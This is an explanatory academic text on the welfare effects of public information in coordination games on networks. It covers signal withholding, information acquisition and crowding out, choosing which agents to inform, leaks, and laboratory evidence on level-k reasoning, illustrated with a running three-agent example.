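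## Will agents share or acquire information when they should?

Some public signals start as one agent's private knowledge, such as an analyst's report that a dealer can publish or keep. Murayama models this choice by giving agent 1 the signal y in addition to her private signal x_1. She decides whether to publish y before she sees what it says, so the others can't infer anything about the state from her silence. Publishing costs nothing. She can't share x_1, which Murayama suggests thinking of as tacit knowledge, such as personal experience.

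### Why Ann keeps her signal to herself

If agent 1 keeps y to herself, the others play their private signals, which are all they have. She plays her best estimate of the state, which y makes slightly more accurate, and gains 1 − γ in units of 1/τ_x. Anyone who wants to match her also gains a little, because her action is now closer to the state. The total payoff rises by (1 − γ)(1 + d_1^in) in the same units.

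The table compares Ann's two options in the running example, with α = 0.2 and β = γ = 0.95. All changes are relative to when nobody has y.

| | Ann keeps y | Ann publishes y |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | +0.05 | −0.41 |
| **Bob and Carol together** | 0 | +2.47 |
| **Total** | +0.05 | +2.06 |

Ann keeps the signal private, so the group forgoes a gain of 2.01. She knows that Bob would follow a published signal far from the state, and that without it he stays where she can match him fairly well. She doesn't count what Bob and Carol would gain from having a common signal to follow.

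Murayama proves that agents share too little exactly when two conditions hold. Agent 1 has to prefer keeping the signal:

c_1² − Σ_j g_1j c_j(c_j − 2) < 1.

And the group has to prefer that she publish it:

Σ_i [c_i² − d_i^in c_i(c_i − 2)] > 1 + d_1^in.

For Ann, the left side of the first condition is −8.2. In the second, the left side is 41.3 and the right side is 1.

The first condition is easier to meet than the condition for a loss from a public signal, which has zero in place of one. Ann may therefore withhold a signal even when publishing it would leave her better off than if it had never existed. At α = 0.01, she would gain 0.02 by publishing the signal but gains 0.05 by keeping it to herself. With β and γ unchanged, she withholds at every α between zero and 0.69. On a regular network nobody withholds, because each agent gains at least 1 − γ from a public signal, and more if she wants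 to match others at all.

Withholding does more harm when the core is larger. Each core agent gains 1.24 from publication, so if Ann faced a core of twenty with the same out-degrees, her silence would lower the group's total welfare by 24.3 instead of 2.01. A larger periphery reduces the harm, because other peripheral agents share Ann's interest in keeping Bob away from the signal. With six newcomers, counting Ann, publication would raise total welfare by less than keeping the signal does, so her silence is better for the group. An official announcement, by contrast, does the most damage when the periphery is large.

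Bob and Carol could pay Ann to publish. She would need at least 0.46 to cover what she loses by publishing, and they would gain 2.47. Murayama's model has no such payments, and in a decentralized market the core might not know that Ann has anything to sell.

Murayama focuses on agents sharing too little, but the same formulas imply that they can also share too much. Suppose Bob holds the signal y and has seven followers. He gains 1.24 by publishing it and 0.05 by keeping it private, so he publishes. The total payoff then falls by 0.41, whereas it would have risen by 0.17 if he had kept y private.

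### Talking and listening

In organizations, people mostly share information in pairs, and doing so takes time. *Information Gathering in Organizations* (Calvó-Armengol and de Martí Beltran, 2009) models agents who face a common decision problem, need some coordination, and share private information through pairwise channels. It analyzes how the pattern of channels affects individual behaviour and total welfare.

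In that model the channels are given, whereas in *Communication and Influence* (Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat, 2011 working paper, published in 2015) agents choose how much to communicate. Each agent observes her own state, which is unrelated to anyone else's, and wants her action to match it while staying close to the actions of certain colleagues. Messages are truthful but contain two errors. The sender can reduce one by putting more effort into speaking, for example by writing a clearer report, and the receiver can reduce the other by listening more carefully.

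Both sides communicate too little. If a planner chose everyone's effort and left the actions to the agents, all speaking and all listening would increase, because each person ignores how much her colleagues benefit. The shortfall is worse for speaking. A listener uses what she learns to improve her own action, which affects every part of her payoff. A speaker benefits only through the gap between her action and that one listener's. If speaking and listening are equally costly, the ratio of speaking to listening on a link is

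√(speaker's motive towards the listener / listener's total payoff weight).

Suppose each agent has a total weight of one and spreads 0.9 of it evenly over ten colleagues. Agents then put √0.09, or 30%, as much into speaking as into listening, while the planner would put equal amounts into both. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues suggest that this is why firms adopt management methods that require workers to set aside time to tell others what they know.

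They also describe what happens when two of three colleagues form a clique, caring more about each other and less about the third. The two talk less to the outsider, who at first listens to them more carefully because each clique member's state now affects both members' actions. Once the clique is tight enough, its members say so little that the outsider listens less too.

Ann would withhold the signal even though publishing it is free, because she gains when Bob doesn't have it. In the speaking and listening model, a speaker saves effort by communicating less, but she never gains from the listener's ignorance. The listener doesn't see how much effort she made, so making less effort adds noise to her message without changing how strongly the listener relies on it. Everyone sees Ann's choice, by contrast, and it determines whether Bob has a signal to follow.

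### When messages travel only a short way

In *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026) studied agents who are willing to share information but can reach only those nearby. Their game has no unknown state, and each agent picks one of two actions and wants to match her neighbours, as when people settle on a name for something new. Before choosing, agents can send messages up to a fixed number of links away. Neither action is favoured in advance, so agents have to use the messages to choose between them.

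Suppose the agents stand in a long line, messages travel ten links, and the line is divided into communities of 21. A leader in the middle of each community picks an action at random and tells the others, so everyone within a community matches. Adjoining communities pick different actions half the time, and one link in 21 crosses a boundary, so about 2.4% of neighbouring pairs fail to match.

This works on any network that splits into communities of limited size with few links between them, a property called amenability. Hutchcroft and colleagues show that agents on such networks can come close to perfect coordination in equilibrium. On other networks they cannot, even if everyone follows instructions against her own interest. Many models of "small-world" social networks fall into this second group because too many links cross any boundary one might draw. Agents on these networks fall short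 because their messages don't reach far enough, not because they are reluctant to send them.

A single coin toss that everyone could see would solve the problem on every network. It would also do no harm, because there is no state that the agents' actions need to match.

### Wanting to know what others know

Information may also be costly to acquire. The standard result, from *Knowing What Others Know* (Hellwig and Veldkamp, 2009), is that agents who want to do what others do want the information others have, while agents who want to act differently want information others lack. In the model, agents choose costly signals before playing Morris and Shin's game.

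The result holds even for private signals with unrelated errors. Suppose the state θ has a prior mean of zero and a variance of 1, and an agent's ideal action is (1 − r)θ + rā, where ā is the average action. She can acquire a private signal with precision 1, which halves the variance of her belief about θ. If r = 0.5 and nobody else has a signal, the others all play zero and her ideal action is θ/2. If everyone else has such a signal, the average action is θ/3 and her ideal action is 2θ/3. Her ideal action then varies more with the state, so the signal is worth more to her. When r is negative, the others' response partly offsets hers, so her ideal action varies less and the signal is worth less. The table shows how much the signal reduces her expected squared distance from the ideal action.

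| Coordination motive r | Nobody else has a signal | Everyone else has one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 1.13 | 0.72 |

The effect is stronger when people can buy the same signal. In Hellwig and Veldkamp's example of a newspaper, a page that nobody else reads is only a private signal about the state, but a page that everyone reads also helps each reader predict what the others think, because they all see the same errors. Their formulas imply that at r = 0.5, a page that everybody else reads is worth four times as much as one that nobody else reads. The group can therefore settle on reading many pages or few, even though the game would have only one equilibrium if the information were fixed. More than one outcome remains possible even if each reader's copy contains a little private noise. Only signals with fully independent errors guarantee a single outcome.

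In Myatt and Wallace's (2012) *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games*, players divide their attention among sources that differ in accuracy (how precisely a source identifies the state) and clarity (how easy it is to understand). Players attend to the clearest sources, even inaccurate ones, because an error that all listeners share does little harm to people who mainly want to match one another.

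Murayama argues that core-periphery networks reverse the usual preference for common signals. That argument concerns sharing, however, and the result on acquisition still holds for Ann. The signal y is worth 0.05 to her if nobody else has it and 0.43 if Bob and Carol have it, because it then also helps her predict Bob. She would still prefer that they didn't have it. On a regular network, each agent also values a signal more when others have it, but gains from their having it.

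Suppose y is for sale at 0.3 per person and Bob and Carol have bought it. Ann buys it too, and ends up 0.71 worse off than if nobody had bought it. At a price of 0.5 she wouldn't buy it, and Bob's behaviour would leave her 0.85 worse off.

Even Bob and Carol can regret buying the signal y. For Bob, it is worth 0.05 if Carol doesn't have it and 5.26 if she does. At any price between these figures, there is one equilibrium in which neither buys it and another in which both do. But if both have it, each is only 1.24 better off, before paying, than if neither does. At a price of 3, each may buy it because the other has, and both are then 1.76 worse off than if neither had bought it.

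### Who gathers too little?

Agents also differ in how much they would pay for better private information. Agent i's private error affects her own payoff in proportion to the square of her weight on it, so a slight improvement in the precision of her private signal is worth

(1 − b_i)²/τ_x²

to her. Bob puts 49% of the weight on his private signal and Ann puts 85%. The improvement is therefore worth only about a third as much to Bob as to Ann.

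Myatt and Wallace (2019), in *Information Acquisition and Use by Networked Players*, found that when players on a network choose their sources, more central players acquire less information in total and use fewer signals, which come from relatively clear sources. They also rely more on relatively public signals. These findings don't show whether this behaviour is good for the group.

In the coordination game, an agent's incentive to acquire information often doesn't match the benefit to the group. Bob's private error also hurts everyone who wants to match him. If all agents keep their weights on the two signals fixed, a slight improvement in Bob's private signal is worth 1 + d_B^in times as much to the group as to him. That factor is 2.15 with one follower and 3.35 with seven. With seven followers, the group would benefit slightly more from improving Bob's private signal than from improving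 Ann's, but Bob has far less reason to pay for it.

Leister (2020), in *Information acquisition and welfare in network games*, compares the agents' choices with a planner's on networks where some agents want to match others and some want to differ. The precision of agents' signals varies less from person to person than the planner would want. Leister proposes publicizing how much each agent has invested in information.

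Coordination motives can also shape the network through which information travels. Murayama reports that Herskovic and Ramos (2020) showed that agents who want to coordinate form core-periphery networks to exchange information. This result is also about behaviour. The links in such a network represent who learns from whom, which may differ from who wants to match whom.

Getting agents to use their information efficiently would not by itself get them to gather the right amount. *Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014) showed this for populations without a network. In our example, even if Bob gave each signal the efficient weight, he would still ignore his followers' losses when deciding how much to spend on a better signal. *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2025) proposes a subsidy for firms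 whose investments benefit one another. If suitably designed, it leads firms to collect and use information in society's interest, even though the government can't verify what they collect or how they use it. Bob would need a different subsidy from Carol because more people depend on him.

### Does public information crowd out private information?

A good public signal reduces the value of private ones, so agents may respond to it by gathering less information of their own. Economists call this crowding out. In Morris and Shin's game with private precision for sale at a constant price c, each agent buys

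τ_x = 1/√c − τ_y/(1 − r),

as long as this is positive. At r = 0.75, one unit of public precision displaces four units of private precision.

Colombo and Femminis (2007), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, found that more public precision still raises welfare if it costs no more at the margin than private precision, however strongly agents want to match. This holds even though Morris and Shin's agents already neglect their private signals. Actions become less accurate, but agents save more on information than they lose from the inaccuracy. Much of that spending was wasteful. With r = 0.75 and no public signal, three quarters of what an agent gains from a better private signal comes at the expense of others, because it helps her beat them at guessing the average action.

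Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, showed how much this depends on the constant price. More precise public information is certain to raise welfare for every r only if the cost of private precision is linear over the relevant range. If each additional unit of private precision costs more than the last, agents cut back on it less when public information improves, and they save less. The next table shows the effect, at r = 0.75, of adding a public signal of precision 0.1 when agents start with a private precision of 1 and a mean squared error of 1.

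| Cost of private precision | New private precision | New mean squared error | Change in payoff before costs | Saving on information | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | 2.20 | −0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Rises with the cube | 0.82 | 1.63 | −0.16 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Precision is fixed | 1.00 | 1.33 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |

When the cost is proportional to precision raised to the power ρ, Ui finds that better public information can lower welfare if r exceeds (ρ + 1)/(2ρ). This threshold is 0.75 for quadratic costs and 0.67 for cubic ones. As ρ grows, the threshold approaches Morris and Shin's value of one half.

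The result also depends on what information agents can acquire. In *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022), Ui lets them choose the form of their private information as well as its precision. Public information can then lower welfare even when r is below one half, because crowding out private information itself becomes harmful. By contrast, in *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* (2024), Aoyagi found that in asset markets, demand for private information first rises and then falls as public information about an asset improves. This could explain why free and paid information coexist.

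Under the first section's payoff, which counts losses from mismatch, public information that crowds out private information does no harm on a regular network if each unit of private precision has the same cost, c. As long as agents still acquire some private information, each extra unit of public precision raises everyone's payoff, after costs, by c(1 + d)/(1 − d), where d is the common out-degree.

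However, it can greatly harm someone in Ann's position. Suppose that private precision has a constant price at which Ann, Bob and Carol would each buy 19 units if there were no public signal. A public signal of precision 1 then arrives. Bob and Carol care so much about matching each other that they stop buying private information and play y. Ann still buys some. The table compares this with the running example, where private precision is fixed. Payoffs are in units of 1/19, as before, and include the savings on information.

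| | Private precision fixed at 19 | Private precision for sale |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's and Carol's private precision | 19 | 0 |
| Ann's private precision | 19 | 14.2 |
| Bob's mean squared distance from the state | 5.23 | 19 |
| Change in Ann's payoff | −0.41 | −2.39 |
| Change in Bob's payoff, and in Carol's | +1.24 | +2.00 |
| Followers needed for the total to fall | 7 | 2 |

Bob now has no private information to keep his action near the state, so Ann loses almost six times as much as before. Two followers are enough to make the signal harmful to the group. Linear costs make the harm worse here because they let Bob give up all his private information, whereas in Morris and Shin's game they guarantee a gain from better public information. If the marginal cost of precision rose steeply enough, Bob would keep most of his private information, and the outcome would be closer to the left-hand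 column.

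## Would it help to inform only some agents?

An official with a noisy forecast can tell only some people instead of publishing it or keeping it secret. Under the accuracy criterion, which counts only how far actions are from the state, this is often better than telling everyone or no one. When losses from mismatch between people's actions also count, telling everyone is more often best. If it isn't, the official may have to leave out different people than under the accuracy criterion.

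### A limited audience among identical agents

Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, took Morris and Shin's contest and let the official give the signal y to a share P of the agents. The others see only their private signals and play them, so their average action equals the state. For an informed agent, only a share P of the crowd can follow y, and her motive to match the crowd pulls her towards y as if it were rP instead of r. Her weight on the signal is

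b = (1 − γ)/(1 − γrP).

A smaller audience therefore makes each informed agent overreact less, but it also leaves more people without useful information. The best compromise is

P* = 1/(3γr),

or everyone, if this exceeds one. At P* the informed give the signal exactly 1.5 times the weight its precision warrants. The table uses the earlier example with r = 0.75, τ_x = 1 and τ_y = 0.1.

| Share informed | Weight the informed put on y | Mean squared error, whole population |
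|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.000 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.978 |
| 49% (best) | 14% | 0.967 |
| 73% | 18% | 1.000 |
| 100% | 29% | 1.327 |

In Morris and Shin's model, the official would have to withhold this signal, but an official who can limit the audience can release it to some agents. Cornand and Heinemann prove that when the best share of agents receives the signal, making it more precise always does more good. They conclude that an official should limit the signal's audience but never its precision.

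Limiting the audience can help even when the public signal is much more precise than the ones Morris and Shin warn about. Full release is best only if τ_y/τ_x is at least 3r − 1, which is 1.25 at r = 0.75 and approaches 2 as r approaches one. Svensson's point that central banks know more than private agents therefore doesn't establish that full release is best. However, the gain from restricting a good signal is small. If the two kinds of signal are equally precise and r = 0.75, the best share of agents to inform is 89%, which gives an error of 0.667, compared with 0.680 under full release.

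The benefits are also unequal. In the example in the table, every agent's payoff is −0.25 without the signal and −0.33 if everyone sees it. With the best audience, the informed get −0.14 and the uninformed get −0.34, because the informed can guess the average action more accurately. The uninformed do slightly worse than if the official had told everyone, even though the average payoff is higher.

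### One leader or two

To apply the accuracy criterion to a network, Murayama changes the 2020 paper's payoffs so that the losses from mismatch cancel when payoffs are summed. Each agent still loses when she fails to match her neighbours, but now gains a share of the mismatch losses among everyone else. She can't influence those losses, so she behaves as before. The total then depends only on each agent's squared distance from the state, multiplied by 1 − d_i, the weight she places on the state.

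The public signal changes agent i's mean squared distance from the state by (1 − γ)c_i(c_i − 2), in units of 1/τ_x. It therefore does harm exactly when

Σ_i (1 − d_i)c_i(c_i − 2) > 0.

A public signal can reduce welfare only if at least one agent has a centrality above two, which requires a chain of two or more links. A market with one leader has no such chain. In Murayama's example, a prominent investor looks only at an asset's fundamental value, and the small investors around them try to guess what they will do. All centralities are below two, so every term in the sum is negative and the signal helps, however many followers there are and however strongly they want to match the leader.

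A second leader can reverse this if the two leaders want to match each other. With β = γ = 0.95, the leaders behave like Bob and Carol, and followers with a motive of 0.2 behave like Ann. Everyone ends up further from the state, so each additional follower adds to the harm. Followers with a motive of 0.05 have a centrality of 1.49 and move closer to the state, and twelve of them are enough to make the signal beneficial again. Murayama gives a sufficient condition for harm that holds for any number of followers. If each follower places a weight of at least ω on the leaders, and private signals are precise enough, a public signal does harm when the leaders' mutual motive exceeds 1/(1 + ω), which is 0.83 for ω = 0.2.

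In the paper on large networks, Murayama finds that a public signal does harm if and only if the mean square of the agents' centralities is large enough, which can happen even when coordination motives are arbitrarily small on average. By the formula above, if everyone's distance from the state counts equally, the condition is that the average of (c_i − 1)² exceeds one. Because of the squaring, a few very central agents can raise this average a lot. For example, if twelve of a thousand people form six pairs like Bob and Carol and the rest care only about the state, the average coordination motive is 0.011, but the average of (c_i − 1)² is 1.03, so the signal raises the population's mean squared error. It lowers the error of each of the other 988 people by 5%, but raises that of each of the twelve from 1 to 5.23.

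This depends heavily on how the criterion weights the twelve. If each person's error counts in proportion to 1 − d_i, as in the 2020 paper, a pair like Bob and Carol hardly matters, and the signal does harm only if such pairs make up at least 19% of the population. With β and γ both at 0.99, that threshold is 4%.

### Choosing the audience

Murayama's 2020 paper also lets the official choose which agents receive the signal. Each uninformed agent plays her private signal. An informed agent's best guess of an uninformed neighbour's action is her own estimate of the state, so a motive towards that neighbour works like extra weight on the state. Agents overreact only because of links between informed agents. For each possible audience, the official can therefore remove everyone else from the network and compute the centralities of those who remain, then choose the audience that minimises the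 sum of (1 − d_i)c_i(c_i − 2) over its members. As with identical agents, the signal should then be as precise as possible.

The next table compares the possible audiences in the running example, with α = 0.2 and β = γ = 0.95. The first column of figures shows the gain by the accuracy criterion, and the second shows the change in total payoff when mismatch losses count as in the first section. Both are relative to informing nobody, in units of 1/τ_x.

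| Audience | Gain in accuracy | Change in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +0.040 | +0.05 |
| Bob | +0.003 | +0.11 |
| Carol | +0.003 | +0.10 |
| Ann and Bob | +0.041 | +0.18 |
| Ann and Carol | +0.043 | +0.15 |
| Bob and Carol | −0.423 | +1.63 |
| All three | −0.535 | +2.06 |

By the accuracy criterion, informing all three does harm, and it is best to inform only Ann and Carol. Neither wants to match the other, so both use the signal only as evidence about the state. Informing only Ann and Bob is almost as good, but Ann then overreacts slightly to the signal because Bob has it too.

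As a general rule, the official should drop anyone whose centrality within the audience exceeds two, because the signal moves that agent's action further from the state and her presence makes others overreact. In a star network, where one agent is linked to all the others, Murayama finds that the official should inform either everyone or everyone except the central agent.

The best audience can also skip a layer of a hierarchy. Suppose that a director wants to match two managers, each manager wants to match two subordinates, all these motives have the same strength ω, and the subordinates care only about the state. If private signals are precise enough and ω is large enough, Murayama's rule informs the director and the subordinates but not the managers. Every chain from the director runs through a manager, so without the managers nobody in the audience has anyone to match. The managers themselves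 count for little, because they place a weight of only 1 − 2ω on the state. At ω = 0.45 and γ = 0.95, however, this raises the gain in accuracy only from 0.195 to 0.205. (For somewhat less precise private signals, the paper recommends leaving out only the director, but by its own formula leaving out one manager is better.)

### When mismatches count as well

The audiences rank very differently in the last column of the table. Informing all three agents is best there, because Bob and Carol gain so much from staying close to each other, and the accuracy criterion leaves that gain out.

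A limited audience can still raise the total payoff when the periphery is large, as in the example with seven followers like Ann.

| Audience | Change in total payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.41 |
| Bob and Carol only | −3.45 |
| The seven followers only | +0.35 |
| Everyone except Bob | +0.45 |
| Everyone except Carol | +0.66 |

The official should now inform Bob but not Carol. If Carol doesn't see the signal, Bob has no reason to overreact to it, and his followers can match him more easily when they have seen the same signal. Everyone gains, including Carol, because Bob's action is closer to the state. Efficient use of a fully public signal would raise total welfare by 1.92, so choosing the audience recovers only part of the welfare lost when agents use the signal inefficiently.

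### Designing the signals themselves

An official might also send different people different signals, a wider problem called information design. *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) identifies every pattern of behaviour that some arrangement of signals could produce in a large population with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed uncertainty. A designer can then find the best pattern first and look for signals that produce it. On a network, Miyashita and Ui's (2025) numerical method can find the best arrangement of signals, which Murayama notes is typically tailored to each agent.

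In the running example, the best design by the accuracy criterion would give Ann, Bob and Carol equally precise signals with separate errors. They would then have no shared error to coordinate on, and all three would play their best estimates, for a gain of 0.045. But an official with only one forecast can't do this, because everyone who receives the forecast shares its error. Cornand and Heinemann argue that adding separate noise to each recipient's copy doesn't help. The noise makes the copies less informative, but they still cluster around the same mistaken forecast and serve as a focal point almost as well as a single announcement.

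### Leaks and unknown networks

Central banks already have ways to reach only part of the market. Cornand and Heinemann list speeches that aren't broadcast, briefings for a few journalists, newspapers with a known circulation, and data buried deep in a website. These methods work only if the information doesn't spread beyond the people who first receive it.

Cornand and Heinemann show that, in the contest among identical agents, no informed agent would want the whole population to learn the public signal y, since the informed would lose their advantage in guessing the average action. An agent who did want to spread y would prefer to pass off a mixture of y and her own private signal as y, so listeners would have reason to discount what she told them. If y is more precise than private signals, their simulations suggest that the informed would prefer an audience even smaller than P*. Banks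 with close ties to the central bank might therefore lobby for more secrecy than is good for the market.

Leaks are much more likely when coordination is valuable in itself. In the example with seven followers, the official wants to inform everyone except Carol. Bob gains 0.05 from this arrangement, but he and Carol would each gain 1.24 if she had the signal too, so both want Bob to tell her. If he does, each follower loses 0.41 instead of gaining 0.08.

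Hüning and Meub (2016), in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, modelled leaks through the media or through other people's visible actions. The informed act first, and the others act after seeing noisy versions of the official signal. The informed expect this and rely on the signal more than they would without leaks, so the best initial audience is smaller. With equally precise public and private signals and r close to one, the best initial audience is 67% of the population without leaks. It falls to 38% when the errors in the leaked versions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and to 28% when the correlation is 0.75. If the leaks are accurate and the official signal is very imprecise, the best policy may again be to release nothing. A moderate leak can be useful, though, because it informs people who would otherwise have only their private signals.

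The official also needs to know who wants to match whom. By the accuracy criterion, informing Ann and Carol gains 0.043, but an official who mistook Bob for Ann would inform Bob and Carol and lose 0.423. A safer rule is to inform only people who don't want to match one another, such as the followers. Each of them then uses the signal only as evidence about the state, so the release cannot do harm by either measure, whatever the rest of the network looks like. The benefit may be small, though. Informing only the seven followers gains 0.35.

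*Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) studies identical agents who pay for private information, and measures welfare as their accuracy minus what they spend. If an official doesn't know the cost of private information and judges each policy by its worst case, more precise public information is always better.

### Acting on the signal instead of releasing it

A central bank can also act on its forecast without disclosing it. James and Lawler add a policy variable g to Morris and Shin's contest, so that agents want to match θ + g instead of the state θ alone. The state might be a demand shock, and g a policy that offsets part of it. The policymaker sees a noisy signal z of the state and commits in advance to a rule that ties g to z. Agents know the rule but see neither z nor g before they act.

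If the policymaker releases nothing, the best rule is g = −(1 − γ)z, where γ now compares the precision of private signals with that of z. An agent with private signal x_i expects θ + g to equal γx_i, and that is what she plays. Her distance from the target is then

γx_i + (1 − γ)z − θ,

which is the error of the best estimate anyone could make from x_i and z together. With γ = 0.95, z = 20 and x_i = 10, the policymaker sets g at −1 and the agent plays 9.5. The outcome is the same as if she had known z, estimated the state at 10.5 and played that without overreacting. The policymaker offsets only part of the expected shock. With full offsetting, agents would expect policy to do all the work and would ignore their own signals.

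In the example with r = 0.75 and τ_y = 0.1, this lowers the mean squared error to 0.909, compared with 0.967 for the best limited audience. James and Lawler prove that, under the best rule, any disclosure lowers welfare, even if the signal is far more precise than private ones. They reach the same conclusion with a different payoff, under which agents would otherwise give public information too little weight.

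The rule also works on a network, even if the policymaker doesn't know the links. If everyone else plays γ times their own private signal, an agent's best guess of both the target and her neighbours' actions is γx_i, no matter whom she wants to match. With Bob, Carol and seven followers, the rule raises the total payoff by 0.93 even when mismatches count, and leaves nobody worse off.

James and Lawler point out that they assume the policymaker is the only source of public information, can adjust policy without cost and has a single objective. The secrecy of g is another strong assumption, since anyone who knows the rule and sees an interest rate can work out z. A regulator who publishes stress test results may also have no way to change the value dealers are trying to estimate.

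## What do experiments and market data say?

In laboratory experiments, people who want to match each other's actions give a public signal more weight than its precision warrants, as the theory predicts, but the extra weight is much smaller than in equilibrium. That extra weight causes the harm, so harm is probably less common than the theory suggests. No experiment seems to have tested Murayama's predictions for networks, and market data mostly show who trades with whom rather than who wants to match whom.

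### How much weight do people give a public signal?

In *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) had 288 people, mainly students, play a two-person coordination game in a laboratory in Strasbourg. In each round, a computer paired them at random and drew an unknown number between 50 and 450. Each player saw a private hint, and both saw a common hint. All hints lay within 10 of the unknown number and were equally precise, so the best estimate of the number gave each a weight of 50%. Each player then chose a number and lost points based on its squared distance from the unknown number, the partner's choice, or both. The payoff had the same form as in the first section, but without Morris and Shin's reward for beating others.

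The table shows the weight on the common hint for each coordination motive r. The main and control sessions ran the games in different orders. For games of at least ten rounds, the figures come from the second half.

| Coordination motive r | Equilibrium weight | Observed, main sessions | Observed, control sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 52% | – |
| 0.5 | 67% | 56% | 54% |
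| 1 | 100% | 77% | 82% |

At r = 0.5, theory predicts that people will give the public signal 17 percentage points more weight than its accuracy justifies, but in experiments they gave it only four to six points more. Their choices moved no closer to equilibrium over 20 or 30 rounds.

At r = 1, the unknown number no longer matters, and two players can match perfectly by both choosing the common hint. This is the obvious equilibrium, though other shared rules are also equilibria. Many players still used their private hints and lost points by doing so. Groups that saw only the common hint averaged 92 points out of a possible 100, while groups that saw both hints averaged 77 at a similarly early stage. Private information can therefore do harm even when players should, in theory, ignore it. After more practice, groups with both hints averaged 88, which was not significantly below 92.

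*Level-k Reasoning in a Generalized Beauty Contest* (Shapiro, Shi and Zillante, 2011) reports a similar experiment with groups of four and coordination motives from 0.15 to 0.95. In the version closest to Morris and Shin's game, 27 people played with one public and one private signal of equal precision. They too gave the public signal less weight than equilibrium predicts, and the difference was significant at every motive except the weakest. At r = 0.95, Bob and Carol's motive, the average action missed the equilibrium action by 45% of the distance between the two signals. However, the experimenters had told everyone that the average of the two signals was the best guess of the state, which may have drawn people towards equal weights.

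People can also neglect a public signal because they pay too little attention to it. Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019), in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, studied a game in which players also acquire their information. Players reacted to public disclosures in the predicted direction, but less strongly than predicted. The experimenters attribute the weaker reaction to inattention and limited reasoning, and conclude that a central bank should care as much about what people attend to as about what it discloses.

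### Why do people react less than predicted?

Equilibrium analysis assumes that Ann reasons about Bob's reasoning about Carol's reasoning, without end. Level-k models assume that people stop after a few steps. In Cornand and Heinemann's version, a level-1 player plays her best estimate of the state, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to the level below. With equally precise signals and r = 0.5, the weights on the public signal at the first three levels are 50%, 62.5% and 65.6%, and they approach the equilibrium weight of 66.7% at higher levels. Most groups in Strasbourg put less weight on the public signal than level-2 players would.

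Shapiro and colleagues number the levels of reasoning differently. Their level 0 players average the two signals, as Cornand and Heinemann's level 1 players do, so their level 1 corresponds to Cornand and Heinemann's level 2. Level 1 was the most common level in most of Shapiro and colleagues' treatments, so the two experiments agree fairly well on how far people typically reason.

But limited reasoning describes average play better than individual play. When one signal was private and players had to match the average action, individual play stayed close to one of the first three levels only 7% to 24% of the time, depending on r. The figure reached 86% in a version where both signals were public, the coordination motive was strong and players had to match half the average action. An average that looks like level 2 may therefore come from people who follow no particular level.

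People may also misjudge what a shared signal reveals about others. Cornand and Heinemann asked players to estimate an unknown number and then to guess their partner's estimate. Since the partner had seen the same shared signal, the best guess puts 75% of the weight on it. People who had not yet played a game with a coordination motive put only 57% on it, while those who had played such games put 72%.

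At first, Cornand and Heinemann concluded that this mistake was too small to explain the results. They calculated what players would do if they reasoned without limit but misjudged their partners as much as observed. In 22 of 24 groups, people relied on their private hints even more than this calculation predicted. But the published version, *Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information in games* (2013), presents the mistake about other people's beliefs as the main lesson.

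### What does limited reasoning do to the harm?

In Morris and Shin's game, a public signal is worse than none only if agents give it more than twice the weight its precision justifies. A level-2 agent gives it 1 + γr times the justified weight, which is always less than twice. At level 3, the multiple is 1 + γr + (γr)², which exceeds two when γr is above 0.62. For the public signal to be worse than none at this level, private signals must be more than 1.6 times as precise as the public one, even if agents care almost only about matching each other's actions.

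Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, also show that a more precise public signal always improves accuracy if nobody reasons beyond level 2, and that the same holds for the mixture of levels they estimate from their experiment. They warn that a small share of equilibrium players could be enough to make a more precise signal harmful, because people at levels 1 and 2 gain little from it while people at high levels can lose a lot.

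When losses from mismatch count too, agents with limited reasoning rely too much on their private signals, so making those signals more precise can lower the total payoff. At level 2, this can happen if r is above 0.6 and private signals are less than three times as precise as the public one. In equilibrium, however, identical agents with this payoff always gain from better private signals.

An official also has less reason to limit the audience. In the previous section's example, with r = 0.75 and a public signal a tenth as precise as a private one, the best audience under the accuracy criterion was 49% of the population. If everyone reasons at level 2, Cornand and Heinemann's formula raises it to 85%, and full release is best once the public signal is about three quarters as precise as a private one. Cornand and Heinemann also report that, contrary to their earlier view, adding separate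 noise to each recipient's copy can achieve the same accuracy as restricting the audience (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2014).

James and Lawler's advice to act on the forecast without disclosing it still holds when people's reasoning is limited. In their model, disclosure does not change welfare if everyone is at level 1, but it lowers welfare at level 2.

### How far ahead do Bob and Carol have to think?

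None of these papers applies levels of reasoning to a network, but the table below does so for Ann, Bob and Carol. It assumes that all three reason at the same level, starting from their best estimates of the state. At level k, their weights on the public signal include chains of coordination motives with up to k − 1 links. The payoffs come from putting these weights into Murayama's formulas, with α = 0.2 and β = γ = 0.95. The table shows changes relative to having no public signal, in units of 1/τ_x. The last column replaces Ann with seven followers like her.

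| Level | Bob's weight on the public signal | Ann's weight | Change in Ann's payoff | Change in total, seven followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | +0.079 | +0.93 |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | +0.093 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 14% | 7% | +0.094 | +1.61 |
| 5 | 21% | 8% | +0.071 | +1.86 |
| 8 | 29% | 10% | +0.003 | +1.78 |
| 9 | 31% | 10% | −0.022 | +1.70 |
| Equilibrium | 51% | 15% | −0.412 | −0.41 |

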